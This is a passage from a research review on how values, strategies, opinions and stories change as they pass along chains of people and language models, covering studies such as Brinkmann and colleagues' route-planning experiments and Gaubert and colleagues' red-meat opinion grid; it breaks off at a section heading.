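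The human readers noticed some of the changes. Compared with readers of the original, those who read the processed text about the university speaker found their text much less balanced, were less confident in their own position, and rated safety as more important (4.43 out of 5, compared with 4.00). Their support for hosting the speaker was about the same, so the weighting had shifted without changing the verdict. However, readers rated the processed passages on sweeteners as more credible than the originals, whether the original was cautious or confident. Nobody in these studies wrote anything for a later model to read, unlike in the networks of people and models discussed below.

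### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Retold stories reveal values only indirectly, but in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had models write their values down. The text passed along the chain was a system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each of six models began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with itself, and either adopted it or stopped. After each change, it left a message for the next version. Stroganov asked the model to make itself better, make itself happier, or do whatever it liked. Each model ran three times under each of these three conditions, for 54 runs in all.

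Stroganov compared the final prompts by checking each one for words from 14 families of values, such as honesty, care and playfulness. The overlap between two prompts is the number of families that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If one prompt mentions honesty, curiosity and care and another mentions honesty, curiosity and safety, they share two families out of four, an overlap of 0.5. The average overlap was 0.587 between runs of the same model and 0.476 between runs of different models. When Stroganov shuffled the model labels at random, the average overlap between runs with the same label was 0.493.

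This is good evidence that a model's identity influences the values it writes down, but the difference is modest. A separate analysis of the first and last prompts found honesty, clarity and curiosity in most runs of every model. Those values were already present in the first prompt each model adopted.

Since every run started from an empty prompt, the experiment does not test whether different starting values converge. The models may just have written down what they would have said if asked. Stroganov checked this by asking five of the models directly about their values. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers, but the margins were small (0.03 to 0.17), partly because a typical set of answers mentioned 11 to 13 of the 14 families.

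The runs also show that wording can change without much else changing. GPT-4o continued one run for 101 versions, and about 30% of the distinct words in a typical version were new. For example, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering". Stroganov sampled 20 of these revisions and had GPT-4o compare answers written under the old and new prompts without knowing which was which. Its preference always flipped when the answers were swapped, so it could not reliably tell them apart. Keyword counts can miss the difference between new vocabulary and new behaviour, and the study measured the models' values only from the text of the prompts.

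The request also affected how often the models' prompts mentioned the user. When the models tried to improve themselves, 99% of their prompts did, compared with 31% when they tried to make themselves happier. The second request asked the models to look after themselves, so the drop doesn't show that their values shifted away from serving others.

Ko and Geiping examined what happens when models with different tendencies meet. Two models debated one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. The researchers turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then subtracted the average for its topic to isolate what was typical of the model. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards a region of their own, and they still did so when neither copy had a side to defend. (The score that Ko and Geiping report for how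 far apart these regions lie cannot fall below one, even for identical sets of replies, because it counts the scatter within both sets as distance between them. Better evidence comes from the repeated runs, which returned to similar regions.)

When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's region. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved little but drew other models strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano moved easily. Similarly, in Navarro and colleagues' mixed chains, learners with strong priors had more influence. But the habits that spread from Claude Haiku included commenting on the debate itself, which is a matter of style, so a model could pick up another's way of arguing without adopting its view of the death penalty.

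### Simulated people who rarely change their minds

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had models express the values of 1,238 personas based on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from "survival" (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to "self-expression". The personas discussed topics such as unemployment benefits and water limits for farmers in 3,895 conversations, and their later prompts included a summary of each conversation. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged which values the personas expressed.

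| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly expressed their assigned values at the start | 44% | 45% | 32% |
| Changed values later | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Moderate on both scales at the end (20% when assigned) | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Traditional and survival-oriented at the end (10% when assigned) | 18% | 37% | 39% |

Most personas misrepresented their assigned values from the start and then changed little. The exact figures are uncertain because Gemini 3 Flash agreed only moderately with two human annotators on a sample of 40 conversations, and another model agreed with them much less. If a judge read moderate remarks as leaning one way, the moderate group would also look smaller than it was.

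The low rate of later change does not rule out attractors, because how much drift we see depends on when we start measuring. A very strong pull and no pull at all would both produce little change from the second step onwards. Suppose a persona's assigned position is 80, the model tends towards 50, and each step keeps only a tenth of the remaining distance. The persona's first answer is 53 and its second is 50.3. Someone who took the first answer as the baseline would find a drift of less than three points, although the persona had already moved 27 points from its assigned position.

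Other chains also changed most near the start. In the 2023 experiments, most of the change came in ChatGPT's first summary. When Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a news article with 26 facts and details along a chain, about two thirds disappeared within the first 20 steps, and the number left stayed near nine for the remaining 80.

The design of the persona study also tends to reduce the measured drift. Atif and colleagues compared each persona's first two conversations with its full history, which included those two and averaged only about six conversations. The personas could also draw on their assigned profile in each conversation, much as every generation can read the same scripture or constitution. In a chain of retellings, only the first participant sees the original story. The study therefore doesn't show that values would remain stable in a chain that passes on only what the last speaker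 said.

A pull in the first step would explain the timing, but it is less clear what the models were pulling towards. The largest movement was from traditional and balanced to traditional and survival-oriented. We might have expected personas to become more secular and self-expressive, because earlier research cited by Atif and colleagues found that models leaned towards Western, liberal positions. The topics may partly explain the difference. People who discuss farm prices, benefits and the retirement age will naturally talk about economic security, and a judge could take that as a survival orientation.

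The models also seem to have inferred values from other details. When Atif and colleagues removed age, occupation, country and similar information from 82 personas, leaving the value profile, the share who clearly expressed their assigned values rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini. Unlike the full sample, these personas were spread evenly over the possible profiles, which may account for some of the improvement. If a model replaces a poor farmer's stated values with those it associates with poor farmers, it is applying a prior about who holds which values, not about which values are right. But the movement towards survival continued even without the personal details, so assumptions about particular groups cannot account for all of it.

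## Machine-discovered strategies passed down chains of people

Chains of only models show where the models' inclinations lead, but not whether people would keep what a machine has contributed. In the board game Go, for example, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly with a move that it estimated a human had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, note that people's moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, when one became publicly available. But professionals now train with these programs every day, so Go cannot show what people would retain if they no longer had them.

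Two experiments by overlapping teams tested this directly. The machine's contribution disappeared within a few players in the first experiment but usually lasted to the end of the chain in the second.

### A route that people lost

In the 2022 experiment, 177 people planned routes through small networks. Each network had six nodes with two arrows leading out of each node, and every arrow was worth −100, −20, 20 or 140 points. Players saw the whole network, watched an animation of the previous player's route with its score, and then had 15 seconds to enter eight moves. The eight players in a chain all worked on the same network, and nobody played the same network twice. In half of the 1,600 chains, an algorithm took the second player's turn.

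People planning such routes tend to stop exploring a path once it includes a large loss. The researchers modelled this with a player who values a move at its immediate points plus a fraction of the points that could follow. From a pilot study, they estimated that people count later points at 80% after an ordinary move but at only 55% after a loss of 100. A path that loses 100 and then gains 140 twice totals 180, but a player with these weights values it at −100 + 0.55 × (140 + 0.8 × 140), or about 39. The player therefore prefers a path that gains 20 three times, which totals only 60 but which the player values at 20 + 0.8 × (20 + 0.8 × 20), or about 49.

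The algorithm had the opposite bias. It counted later points at 95% of their value after a large loss and at 50% after any other move. The researchers tuned it to score about as well as a person overall because they wanted to test a different bias rather than superior skill. If its own route scored lower than the previous player's, it repeated that player's route.

In networks where avoiding losses lowers a player's score, the player after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the player in the same position in a human-only chain. Human-only chains in these networks improved by only about 4 points per player. The next player's advantage was 13 points, which was not statistically significant, and later players had none. If each later player had kept the same share of the previous player's advantage, as in the formula for decay over human links, the advantage would soon have been too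 small for the experiment to detect.

The researchers also used networks in which avoiding losses is a good strategy, and expected the algorithm to make no difference there. The gains did not differ detectably between the two kinds of network, so it isn't clear that the algorithm's opposite bias caused the improvement.

Players copied more moves from routes with higher scores, but they copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's routes than from human routes with the same score. They did not know which predecessors were human, so a bias against machines as such cannot explain the gap. In human-only chains, too, players copied slightly less from routes that contained more large losses. People seem to have resisted this kind of route, even though they could see its score.

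Brinkmann and colleagues then simulated chains in which each agent either copied its predecessor's solution or produced a new one. Some agents judged solutions by score alone, while others also favoured solutions that matched their own bias. A single algorithm's contribution disappeared in both cases, but faster when agents favoured solutions that matched their bias. As with Griffiths and Kalish's learners, after enough steps the solutions no longer depended on the chain's starting point or on any algorithm near the beginning. When the researchers mixed algorithmic and human-like agents throughout the chain, the improvement lasted.

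### A compromise between bias and score

Human bias can also stop a chain short of the best solution when no machine is involved. In *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, Thompson and Griffiths (2021) worked out where a chain should settle if people's prior favours one solution and the score favours another. Suppose that imperfect memory moves each inherited solution a fraction *r* of the way towards the average of the prior, while the learner's own experiments move it a fraction *g* of the way towards the best solution. The two movements cancel out when the solution lies

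g / (g + r)

of the way from the prior average to the best solution. If *r* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.2, the chain settles a third of the way along, however many people take part.

They tested this with 1,250 people who designed arrowheads for an imaginary hunt by adjusting their width and length. A group of 250 only reproduced the previous person's arrowhead from memory, which showed what kind of arrowhead people tended towards. The other 1,000 formed chains of ten. Each person saw the previous design for three seconds, rebuilt it from memory, tried four variations with feedback on their scores, and submitted a final design.

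The researchers placed the best design in a different position in each of four conditions. The average score was 950 out of 1,000 when the best design was close to people's prior and 856 when it was furthest away. Final designs lay about a third of the way from the prior to the best design, and the chains stopped improving after the third person. Simulated learners without this bias usually found the best design in every condition with the same amount of experimenting.

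The score therefore had a lasting effect. Like the squares in Perfors and Navarro's experiment, it gave every learner evidence from outside the chain, and in all four conditions people did better than they would have with their prior alone. But each person had only one predecessor and could not look for a better one. Thompson and Griffiths left open whether letting people choose their predecessors would weaken or strengthen the effect of bias.

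### A strategy that lasted

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) gave people that choice and redesigned the task. The networks now had 12 points, and players saw the value of an arrow only when they reached the point where it began. Players who avoided losses could earn at most 200 points per move, or 2,000 in ten moves. Players who accepted three losses of 50 could then earn 400 points on each of the other seven moves, for a total of 2,650.

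The 1,155 participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, small neural networks that had learned by trial and error on 1,000 practice networks in about five minutes. The people in the first generation also had five minutes, which was enough for six practice networks.

People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some of these players might be machines, but not which. On each of four networks, they watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the network themselves. Finally, they solved four new networks, and these solutions became the demonstrations for the next generation.

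In nine of the 15 mixed populations, the machines' strategy lasted to the final generation. In the other six, at least one person learned it from a machine, but it later died out. Among the 600 people in human-only populations, one person discovered the strategy, and four others then learned it. Most players avoided losses, and in the first generation they did so more as they practised. One of them wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

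The researchers counted the strategy as present if the best player in a generation averaged more than 2,000 points, so it could last without everyone using it. After learning from others, about 40% of people in the mixed populations described accepting losses on purpose, compared with 2% in the human-only ones. By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations had a line of teachers going back to a machine, even in the six populations that had lost the strategy.

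The mixed populations' lead in average score shrank from about 405 points in the first generation that learned from others to 229 in the last. More than half of the narrowing came from people in the human-only populations getting better. Their estimated average rose by about 100 points, while the mixed populations' fell by only about 70, from 1,887 to 1,815. The shrinking lead therefore overstates any fading of the strategy.

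### Choosing whom to copy

The two experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | 2022 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Players to learn from | One, with no choice | One chosen from five |
| Score shown | Yes | Yes, for all five |
| Machine's skill | About the same as a person's | Far better than most people's |
| What people could learn | A route through one network | A rule that worked on new networks |
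| Practice on each demonstration | Watch once, then play | Watch, repeat, then play |
| Fate of the machine's contribution | Lost within a few players | Lasted in 9 of 15 populations |

Players saw scores in both experiments, but they could use those scores to compare teachers only in the 2026 experiment. In that experiment, about 87% of learners chose the highest scorer of their five candidate teachers. In the first generation that could learn from others, 90% of people in the mixed populations chose a machine as their teacher.

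A sorting experiment tests the effect of this choice more cleanly. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues asked 3,450 people to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time. One method is to compare every pair in a fixed sequence, which is easy to learn but always takes 15 comparisons. A harder method uses the result of each comparison to choose the next, and sometimes needs only five.

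The researchers set up 20 populations of 12 generations each. In half of them, learners could see how well potential teachers had done, and the harder method came to dominate eight of these ten populations. In the other ten, where learners could not see performance, the easier method dominated nine. The harder method remained difficult to learn even so, and about 65% of people who learned from a high performer did not become high performers themselves.

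Choosing whom to learn from can make up for such losses. Suppose that 35% of people who learn from an expert become experts and nobody discovers the method independently. If everyone learns from one randomly chosen predecessor, a population that starts with only experts will be 35% experts in the next generation, then 12%, then 4%. Now suppose that each learner can identify the best of five randomly chosen predecessors and learns from that person. When 28% of a large population are experts, about 81% of learners will find at least one expert among their five. Since 35% of those learners succeed, the next generation again contains about 28% experts, and the method survives. With only two predecessors to choose from, it would still die out.

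In small groups, a method can disappear by chance even when learners choose well whom to learn from. If we apply the same reasoning to groups of eight that start with three machines, and assume that 30% of learners who find an expert learn the strategy, it has about a one in three chance of disappearing within four generations. That is close to the six losses in 15 populations that Brinkmann and colleagues observed in 2026.

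The strategy also had to be learnable. The 2026 team ran ten rounds of pilot studies before they found a suitable task. In early versions, people could not reproduce the strategy even after watching it, and only four of ten managed it when the researchers added a written explanation. Participants also struggled when the strategy required an exact number of losses, so the final version let them take a loss whenever one was available. The researchers removed the 9% of networks in which this rule did worse than avoiding losses, because such exceptions had confused people. In the last pilot, 9 of 20 people imitated the strategy without error. The experiment shows that people can preserve a machine's discovery, but not how often discoveries outside the laboratory would meet these conditions.

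The 2022 task offered no such rule. Accepting losses helped in some networks and hurt in others, so players who copied a route learned little they could use elsewhere. In the 2026 task, many players could put the rule into words, which suggests that they understood it, but the next generation saw only their moves. In the sorting experiment, too, Thompson and colleagues found that demonstrations did more than written descriptions to pass on complex methods, although descriptions helped.

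The 2026 team's simulations separate some of these influences. Each of 20 generations contained 20 agents, and the first generation included up to five machines that could explore far more than the human-like agents. If the better strategy was hard to pass on, it tended to disappear once the machines had gone. It disappeared more often when agents paid less attention to their teachers' scores or when chance made the scores unreliable. When every generation included machines, careful choice of teachers mattered much less.

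These simulations probably overestimate how readily people use better strategies. Simulated agents always used the better strategy once they acquired it, whereas the players in 2022 resisted high-scoring routes that went against their inclinations. A strategy that feels wrong would need a larger or clearer advantage to survive than the simulations imply.

### Values without an agreed score

The laptop dilemma resembles the 2026 task in that keeping the promise to the uncle costs $100 at once, while any benefit, such as his trust, comes later. But a player in the experiment could see that accepting losses led to more points. The seller has no score to go by, because people disagree about how much the uncle's trust is worth. Culture may also shape what people count as a benefit, the subject of *Cultural Incentive Learning*, so the standard for judging a value could change along the chain with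 the value itself.

Neither experiment tested how values are passed on, so applying their results to values requires inference. If a model introduced a moral view that went against people's inclinations and then disappeared, the view would probably fade as the algorithm's routes did in 2022, because its followers would have no visible score to attract others. But millions of people consult language models every day, which is closer to the simulations with machines in every generation. Under those conditions, a model's values could persist even if people were bad at judging them.

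People still have to decide whom to listen to, and without a score they may rely on prestige. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, point out that it is often hard or impossible to assess someone's competence directly. According to one long-standing theory, people then look for indirect signs, such as how much attention others pay to that person.

*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) tested this theory with a general-knowledge quiz in which 269 people could copy answers from others in their group. When participants could see scores, they chose the highest scorer about 94% of the time. Some groups saw scores in the first round, but in the second could see only how often each player had been copied. People who looked at these counts chose the most-copied player about 98% of the time. This was sensible because the earlier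 copying had been based on scores.

In a third set of groups, nobody saw a score. People chose whom to copy in the first round using random ID numbers, so the copying counts from that round were meaningless. People may still have preferred those counts to the ID numbers in the second round, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell. The three best players in the experiment happened to be in these groups, and others copied them only two, three and five times.

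Popularity is thus a useful guide only if some people could recognise quality to begin with. With values, it is unclear who those people would be, so a view could become popular by accident early on and then spread because it was popular. If 40% of a large population holds a view, and each learner adopts whichever view is more common among five randomly chosen predecessors, the share falls to 32% in the next generation, then 19%, then 5%, whatever the view's merits. By contrast, when learners could identify the best of five predecessors, a method known to only 28% of the population survived.

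People might also prefer advisers who resemble them. In a pilot study for the quiz, Brand and colleagues let participants see each other's favourite hobbies, which the researchers had expected to be irrelevant. Participants used the hobbies as often as the copying counts, perhaps because they wanted to copy people with similar interests or outlooks. They rarely copied anyone in that study, so this is weak evidence. If people choose moral advisers in this way, they would resist an unfamiliar value as they would the algorithm's routes, but without a score to counteract that resistance.

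Apparent expertise is another possible substitute, and it could favour language models. In Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, 900 people compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the newspaper column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American, they rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Such ratings may partly reflect good writing. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to a similar study, argues that style explains why people rate models' moral answers so highly. An expert's title may matter less, since Landes and colleagues detected no difference between advice credited to ChatGPT and advice credited to a philosopher.

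A reputation earned on one kind of question could also carry over to another. In the simulations in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, learners who copied everything from the most knowledgeable individual also picked up that individual's worse habits, and they accumulated less knowledge than learners who copied the best version of each skill from whoever had it. Someone who trusts a chatbot because its code works may likewise adopt its view of what people owe their relatives, although working code is no evidence for that view.

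## People and models revising stories and opinions together

Players in the route-planning experiments could see how many points each route had earned. In most of the experiments below, people and language models revised the same opinions, stories or invented words without seeing a score. Each experiment compared people alone, models alone and a mixture of the two. Under the formula for alternating chains, the average of a mixed chain falls between the averages of the people-only and model-only chains. But these experiments mostly measured other things, such as how much the contributions differed from one another, and on those measures the result for the mixture was sometimes not between the results for people alone and models alone.

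### A disagreement about red meat

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment that comes closest to one about values. They filled a five-by-five grid with statements from Claude 3.7 Sonnet answering the question "Does red meat cause cancer and cardiovascular disease?", which they chose because it was engaging without being politically divisive. At the start, the upper part of the grid held 14 yes answers and the lower part held 11 no answers.

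In every round, a new participant took over each of the 25 places in the grid. Each participant read the previous round's statements from their own place and the places directly above, below, left and right, so someone in the middle read five statements and someone in a corner read three. They picked the one "this group would most likely agree with", saw it on screen for a minute, and reworded it to reflect what the same group would probably accept. The new wording became that place's statement for the next round.

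After eight rounds, 200 participants had contributed. One network consisted only of people. Another had equal numbers of people and copies of xAI's model Grok 4 Fast. The people in it did not know that a model had written some of the statements. The researchers also ran networks of Grok alone. In half of those, they asked Grok for its own opinion instead of the group's.

Claude then scored every statement as 1 for yes, −1 for no, or 0 if it was neutral or gave both sides. Gaubert and colleagues measured polarization as the variance of these scores,

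P = (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄)²,

where *N* is the number of statements, z_i is the score of one of them and z̄ is the average score. With 14 yeses and 11 noes, the average is 0.12 and the polarization is 0.99, almost the maximum of 1.

| Network | Participants asked for | Runs | Final polarization | Final neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | The group's view | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Grok only | The group's view | 21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
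| People and Grok | The group's view | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Grok only | Its own view | 21 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The mixed network therefore ended less polarized than either pure network. But polarization would be zero whether everyone said yes, said no, or stayed neutral, so a low figure shows that opinions converged but not which position they converged on.

In the mixed network, the noes disappeared over time, leaving yes and neutral statements. If all the noes were gone by the end, a polarization of 0.20 means the 25 places held either 7 yeses and 18 neutral statements or 18 yeses and 7 neutral ones. The average opinion would have risen from 0.12 to 0.28 in the first case, with most of the network neutral, and to 0.72 in the second. Polarization can't exceed 0.25 in a network with no yeses or no noes, so the people-only network, at 0.45, must still have contained both.

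The last column of the table gives the correlation between each statement's score and the average score of its neighbours. The correlation is high when similar statements sit next to each other, even if the network as a whole is divided. For example, the starting grid, with yeses at the top and noes at the bottom, would score about 0.9. Gaubert and colleagues describe a high value as agreement between neighbours, which is easy to misread as agreement across the network. The mixed network's score of 0.61 suggests that its yes and neutral statements had formed separate patches.

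### Towards the model's view or towards agreement

The "no" answers may have disappeared because Grok tended to answer "yes" and people shifted towards its view. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classes red meat as probably carcinogenic, and the model-written statements often cited the organization and used terms such as "colorectal cancer". Testing this explanation would require the average opinion in the Grok-only networks, but Gaubert and colleagues report only how spread out those opinions were.

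Results from the networks where Grok was asked for its own view suggest that it didn't have a firm one. Every participant in these networks was Grok, so a strong leaning should have eliminated the opposing side within a few rounds. But polarization still averaged 0.57 after eight rounds, which means that at least nine of the 21 networks still contained both yeses and noes. Grok seems to have relied heavily on the statements it read, and the researchers interpret the result the same way.

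A simpler explanation is that participants had to find something a divided group would accept, and a statement that gives both sides some credit is an obvious choice. People's later statements included general advice about eating a varied diet. Asking Grok for the group's view instead of its own lowered polarization by 0.21, nearly as much as the 0.25 difference between the people-only and mixed networks. Since the researchers never asked people for their own opinions, the experiment can't show that anybody's opinion changed. Someone who eats steak every day could accurately report that a group would settle on "in moderation" without changing their own opinion.

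Models may also be unusually ready to agree. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, reran 100 human groups' discussions of a logic puzzle with models, giving each model the answer that one participant had held beforehand. In two follow-up analyses, the model groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by about 34 percentage points in an ordinary chat mode and 44 in a reasoning mode. When Shao changed the puzzle so the models could not have memorised its solution, the reasoning groups still agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers. Such a model could draw a mixed group together without leading it towards any view of its own. But the tendency isn't universal, since Grok's own-opinion networks stayed divided.

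The direction a group moves may depend on how many of its members are models. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which randomly paired participants developed shared conventions in their own words. When AI agents were a small share of the group, they adapted to human-like conventions and helped the group reach consensus. At intermediate shares, convergence became unstable because neither side fully adapted to the other. At high shares, the group again reached a strong consensus, but around norms that the agents had written. Gaubert and colleagues tested only an even split and found low polarization, which fits poorly with the instability at intermediate shares, although the tasks were different.

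Chance could also explain their result. The Grok-only average was 0.36, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.49, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. There was only one people-only run, at 0.45, and one mixed run, at 0.20, and both are well within one standard deviation of the Grok average. If networks with people in them vary as much as networks of Grok, a second run of each could easily reverse their order. Gaubert and colleagues call their findings preliminary and plan to repeat the experiment. The comparison between Grok's two instructions is more secure because it uses 21 runs of each.

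People and Grok also worked under slightly different conditions. Grok received an explanation of the experiment and could see the neighbouring statements again while rewording its choice. This may have made it better at writing something that suited all of them.

Disputes about values would have no equivalent of the medical evidence that favours one side of the red meat question. If 25 people and models had to state what a divided group would accept about the laptop sale, they might well converge on "it depends on the family". Polarization would then be close to zero, even though every one of them might still act as they would have before.

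### Which parts of a story last

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of grid with stories for 25 rounds. Every place started with the same story, in which John panics because he can't find his door key, then hears it jingle inside the house, where his cat has been playing with it. Each participant chose a neighbouring version and elaborated on it creatively. People and GPT-4o had the same instruction, and people did not know that a model might have written what they read.

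One network had 625 people, one had only GPT-4o, and one was mixed. The paper describes the mixed network as half human, but judging by the numbers of participants and model calls, people took 254 turns and GPT-4o took 371. A separate group of people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5. The researchers measured diversity by how little the stories' vocabulary overlapped.

| | People only | GPT-4o only | Mixed |
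|---|---|---|---|
| Average creativity | 2.48 | 3.57 | 2.33 |
| Change in creativity from first round to last | −0.13 | +0.46 | +0.26 |
| Average diversity | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The mixed network's average creativity was close to that of the people-only network and far below that of the GPT-4o-only network, even though GPT-4o took most of the mixed network's turns. Its average diversity was between theirs. Over time, however, diversity fell by 0.03 in the GPT-4o-only network and rose by 0.10 in the mixed network, which ended with the most diverse stories of the three.

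The words "John", "cat" and "keys" lasted to the final round only in the people-only network. "Dreams", "danced" and "celestial" became established only in the GPT-4o network, whose stories kept drifting towards themes of outer space. Neither set of words dominated the mixed network, and its stories fell between the other two kinds in vocabulary and meaning. Shiiku and colleagues attribute the rising diversity to people preserving the characters and objects while GPT-4o added new material.

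The two networks in this comparison differed in how much they still depended on the starting story. GPT-4o dropped most of it, as a learner with a strong prior would, but people were still writing about John and his cat after 25 rounds. The human network may therefore have been far from its stationary distribution, and a longer run might have replaced John with something people find even easier to pass on.

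Part of the mixed network's diversity may also come from combining two kinds of story, which can raise diversity even if no participant influences another. Suppose that two human stories have a similarity of 0.20, as do two model stories, but a human story and a model story have a similarity of only 0.05. If diversity is one minus the average similarity, each pure network has a diversity of 0.80. In an even mixture, half of all pairs contain one story of each kind, so the average similarity falls to 0.125 and the diversity rises to 0.875.

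A larger experiment with the same design suggests that being in a mixed network also influenced what people wrote. *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* compared networks with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots in total, and found that people in mixed networks wrote substantially more diverse stories than people who read only other people's. Because this compares people's stories with other people's stories, pooling human and AI stories can't alone explain the difference. Mixing GPT with Claude gave part of the same benefit, so some of it comes from combining different kinds of writer, human or not. The mixed networks also scored highly on creativity, unlike the single mixed network in the earlier experiment.

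If moral views behaved like these stories, talking to models might widen the range of views in a population, at least for a while. That seems less likely when many people use the same model than when they use several. If participants were asked for consensus rather than creativity, the range would probably narrow.

### A language that both sides can use

An invented language gives each side a reason to adapt, because a word is useful only if the partner understands it. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) tested 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of Llama 3 70B models, and 15 pairs of one person and one model. The language had words for 27 pictures that differed in the shape, colour and number of objects shown. The initial words, such as "watopo" and "pikuku", had no pattern.

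Each partner first learned the words for 15 pictures. The two then played four rounds of a game, taking turns naming a picture for the other to find among four. Finally, each partner named all 27 pictures, including 12 that had not been in the training set. The experimenters told everyone that their partner was human, and nine of the 15 people who played with Llama believed it.

On average, 62% of the words in the model pairs' languages were unique, compared with 84% for pairs of people. The models' words were also longer, and the parts that stood for shape, colour and number came in a more fixed order. The mixed pairs' languages were closer to the human ones on all of these features. However, the mixed pairs identified the right picture less often than either pure group. They were right 66% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, while pairs of people improved from 52% in the first round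 to 80% in the last. The mixed languages also had less systematic structure than those of the model pairs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues think that longer games might have closed the gap in accuracy.

They conclude that Llama was the more flexible partner. In terms of the alternating formula, it gave a large weight to what it read, so people's preferences decided most of the outcome. GPT-4o behaved very differently with John and his cat, but the two models also had different instructions. Llama's prompt included the current vocabulary and a reminder that successful communication was important, whereas GPT-4o had to add ideas of its own. Memory may also have mattered. Before the game, people could reproduce only 10% of the words exactly, compared with 45% for Llama, so people had to invent replacements, which then became part of the language.

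How much a model relies on what it reads therefore probably depends on the task, so one experiment is unlikely to measure it for all purposes. A couple who ask a chatbot to help them word an agreement about money will probably get back their own view of what is fair. If they ask it to suggest what would be fair, more of the answer will come from the model.

Groups that mix people and AI sometimes do better than groups of either alone. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* by Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), ten players took turns trying to find a hidden word. Each made ten guesses, saw how close in meaning each guess was to the target, and passed the best guess so far to the next player. The best guess per turn scored 88 on average in mixed groups, compared with 65 in groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Mixed groups also outscored groups of people, though their guesses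 were less varied than those of the human groups and more varied than those of the Gemini groups. Gemini on its own nearly always stayed close to the word it had inherited, even when that word scored badly. In mixed groups, people's more scattered guesses moved it toward higher-scoring words, so its scores improved greatly, while people's scores barely changed.

This advantage depends on the score, because strange guesses went on to the next player only if they were close to the target. A conversation about values has no such score to filter unusual suggestions, so mixing people and models would not by itself make the result better than what either would have reached alone.

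### One person in a chain of models

When people get only one turn in a mixed chain, it matters which turn they take. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, one contributor planned a story and another wrote it, before it went through two rounds of review and revision. The AI agents were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. Diversity, measured as the average difference in meaning between stories written for the same prompt, was 0.53 for all-human chains and 0.19 for all-AI chains. However, readers rated the AI stories as more creative, at 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35 for the human stories.

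| What people did | Diversity of the final stories | Share of the gap between all-AI and all-human chains |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 0.36 | 49% |
| Wrote the draft | 0.28 | 26% |
| Reviewed, twice | 0.21 | 7% |
| Revised, twice | 0.40 | 62% |

All four results lie between those of the two pure chains, and the reviewers' result is too close to the all-AI figure for the experiment to distinguish them. One passage in the paper attributes the 0.40 to reviewers, but the rest of the analysis shows that it belongs to revisers. None of the four kinds of mixed chain differed reliably from the all-AI chains in creativity, though stories that people had revised had the lowest average, at 4.54.

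Revisers have an obvious advantage because no model edits their final version. The planners' result is more surprising, because under the alternating formula their influence would almost disappear. A plan that still accounts for half the gap after five AI steps has clearly not faded that way, although the gap measures diversity and the formula describes an opinion's position. The agents seem to have kept the plan rather than revising it. The researchers had another model classify the changes made in the pure chains. It classified 44% of the AI agents' changes as paraphrases, while people more often removed or transformed parts of a story.

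Some of the human contribution was lost during revision. Between the first draft and the final version, diversity fell by 0.04 in chains with a human planner and by 0.08 in chains with a human writer. The researchers attribute this to the AI steps. However, diversity fell by 0.11 over the same stages in all-human chains, so some of the loss probably comes from repeated revision, whoever does it.

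People who write about moral questions with a chatbot can divide the work in the same ways. The laptop seller might choose the post's argument and let the model write it, or ask the model for a post and then comment on the result. If the story results carry over, the post will still contain much of the seller's own view after several rounds of polishing if the seller chose the argument, but will mostly contain the model's view if the model chose it, even if the seller has read every draft and asked for changes.

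## People who learn from a model trained on people

In the experiments with stories and invented words, the models were already trained, so people could influence them only through the prompt. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) trained a model on one group's answers and then had other people work with it. Their main experiment is about how people see faces rather than what they value, but it follows a bias from people to a model and back to people.

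### A slight bias towards sadness

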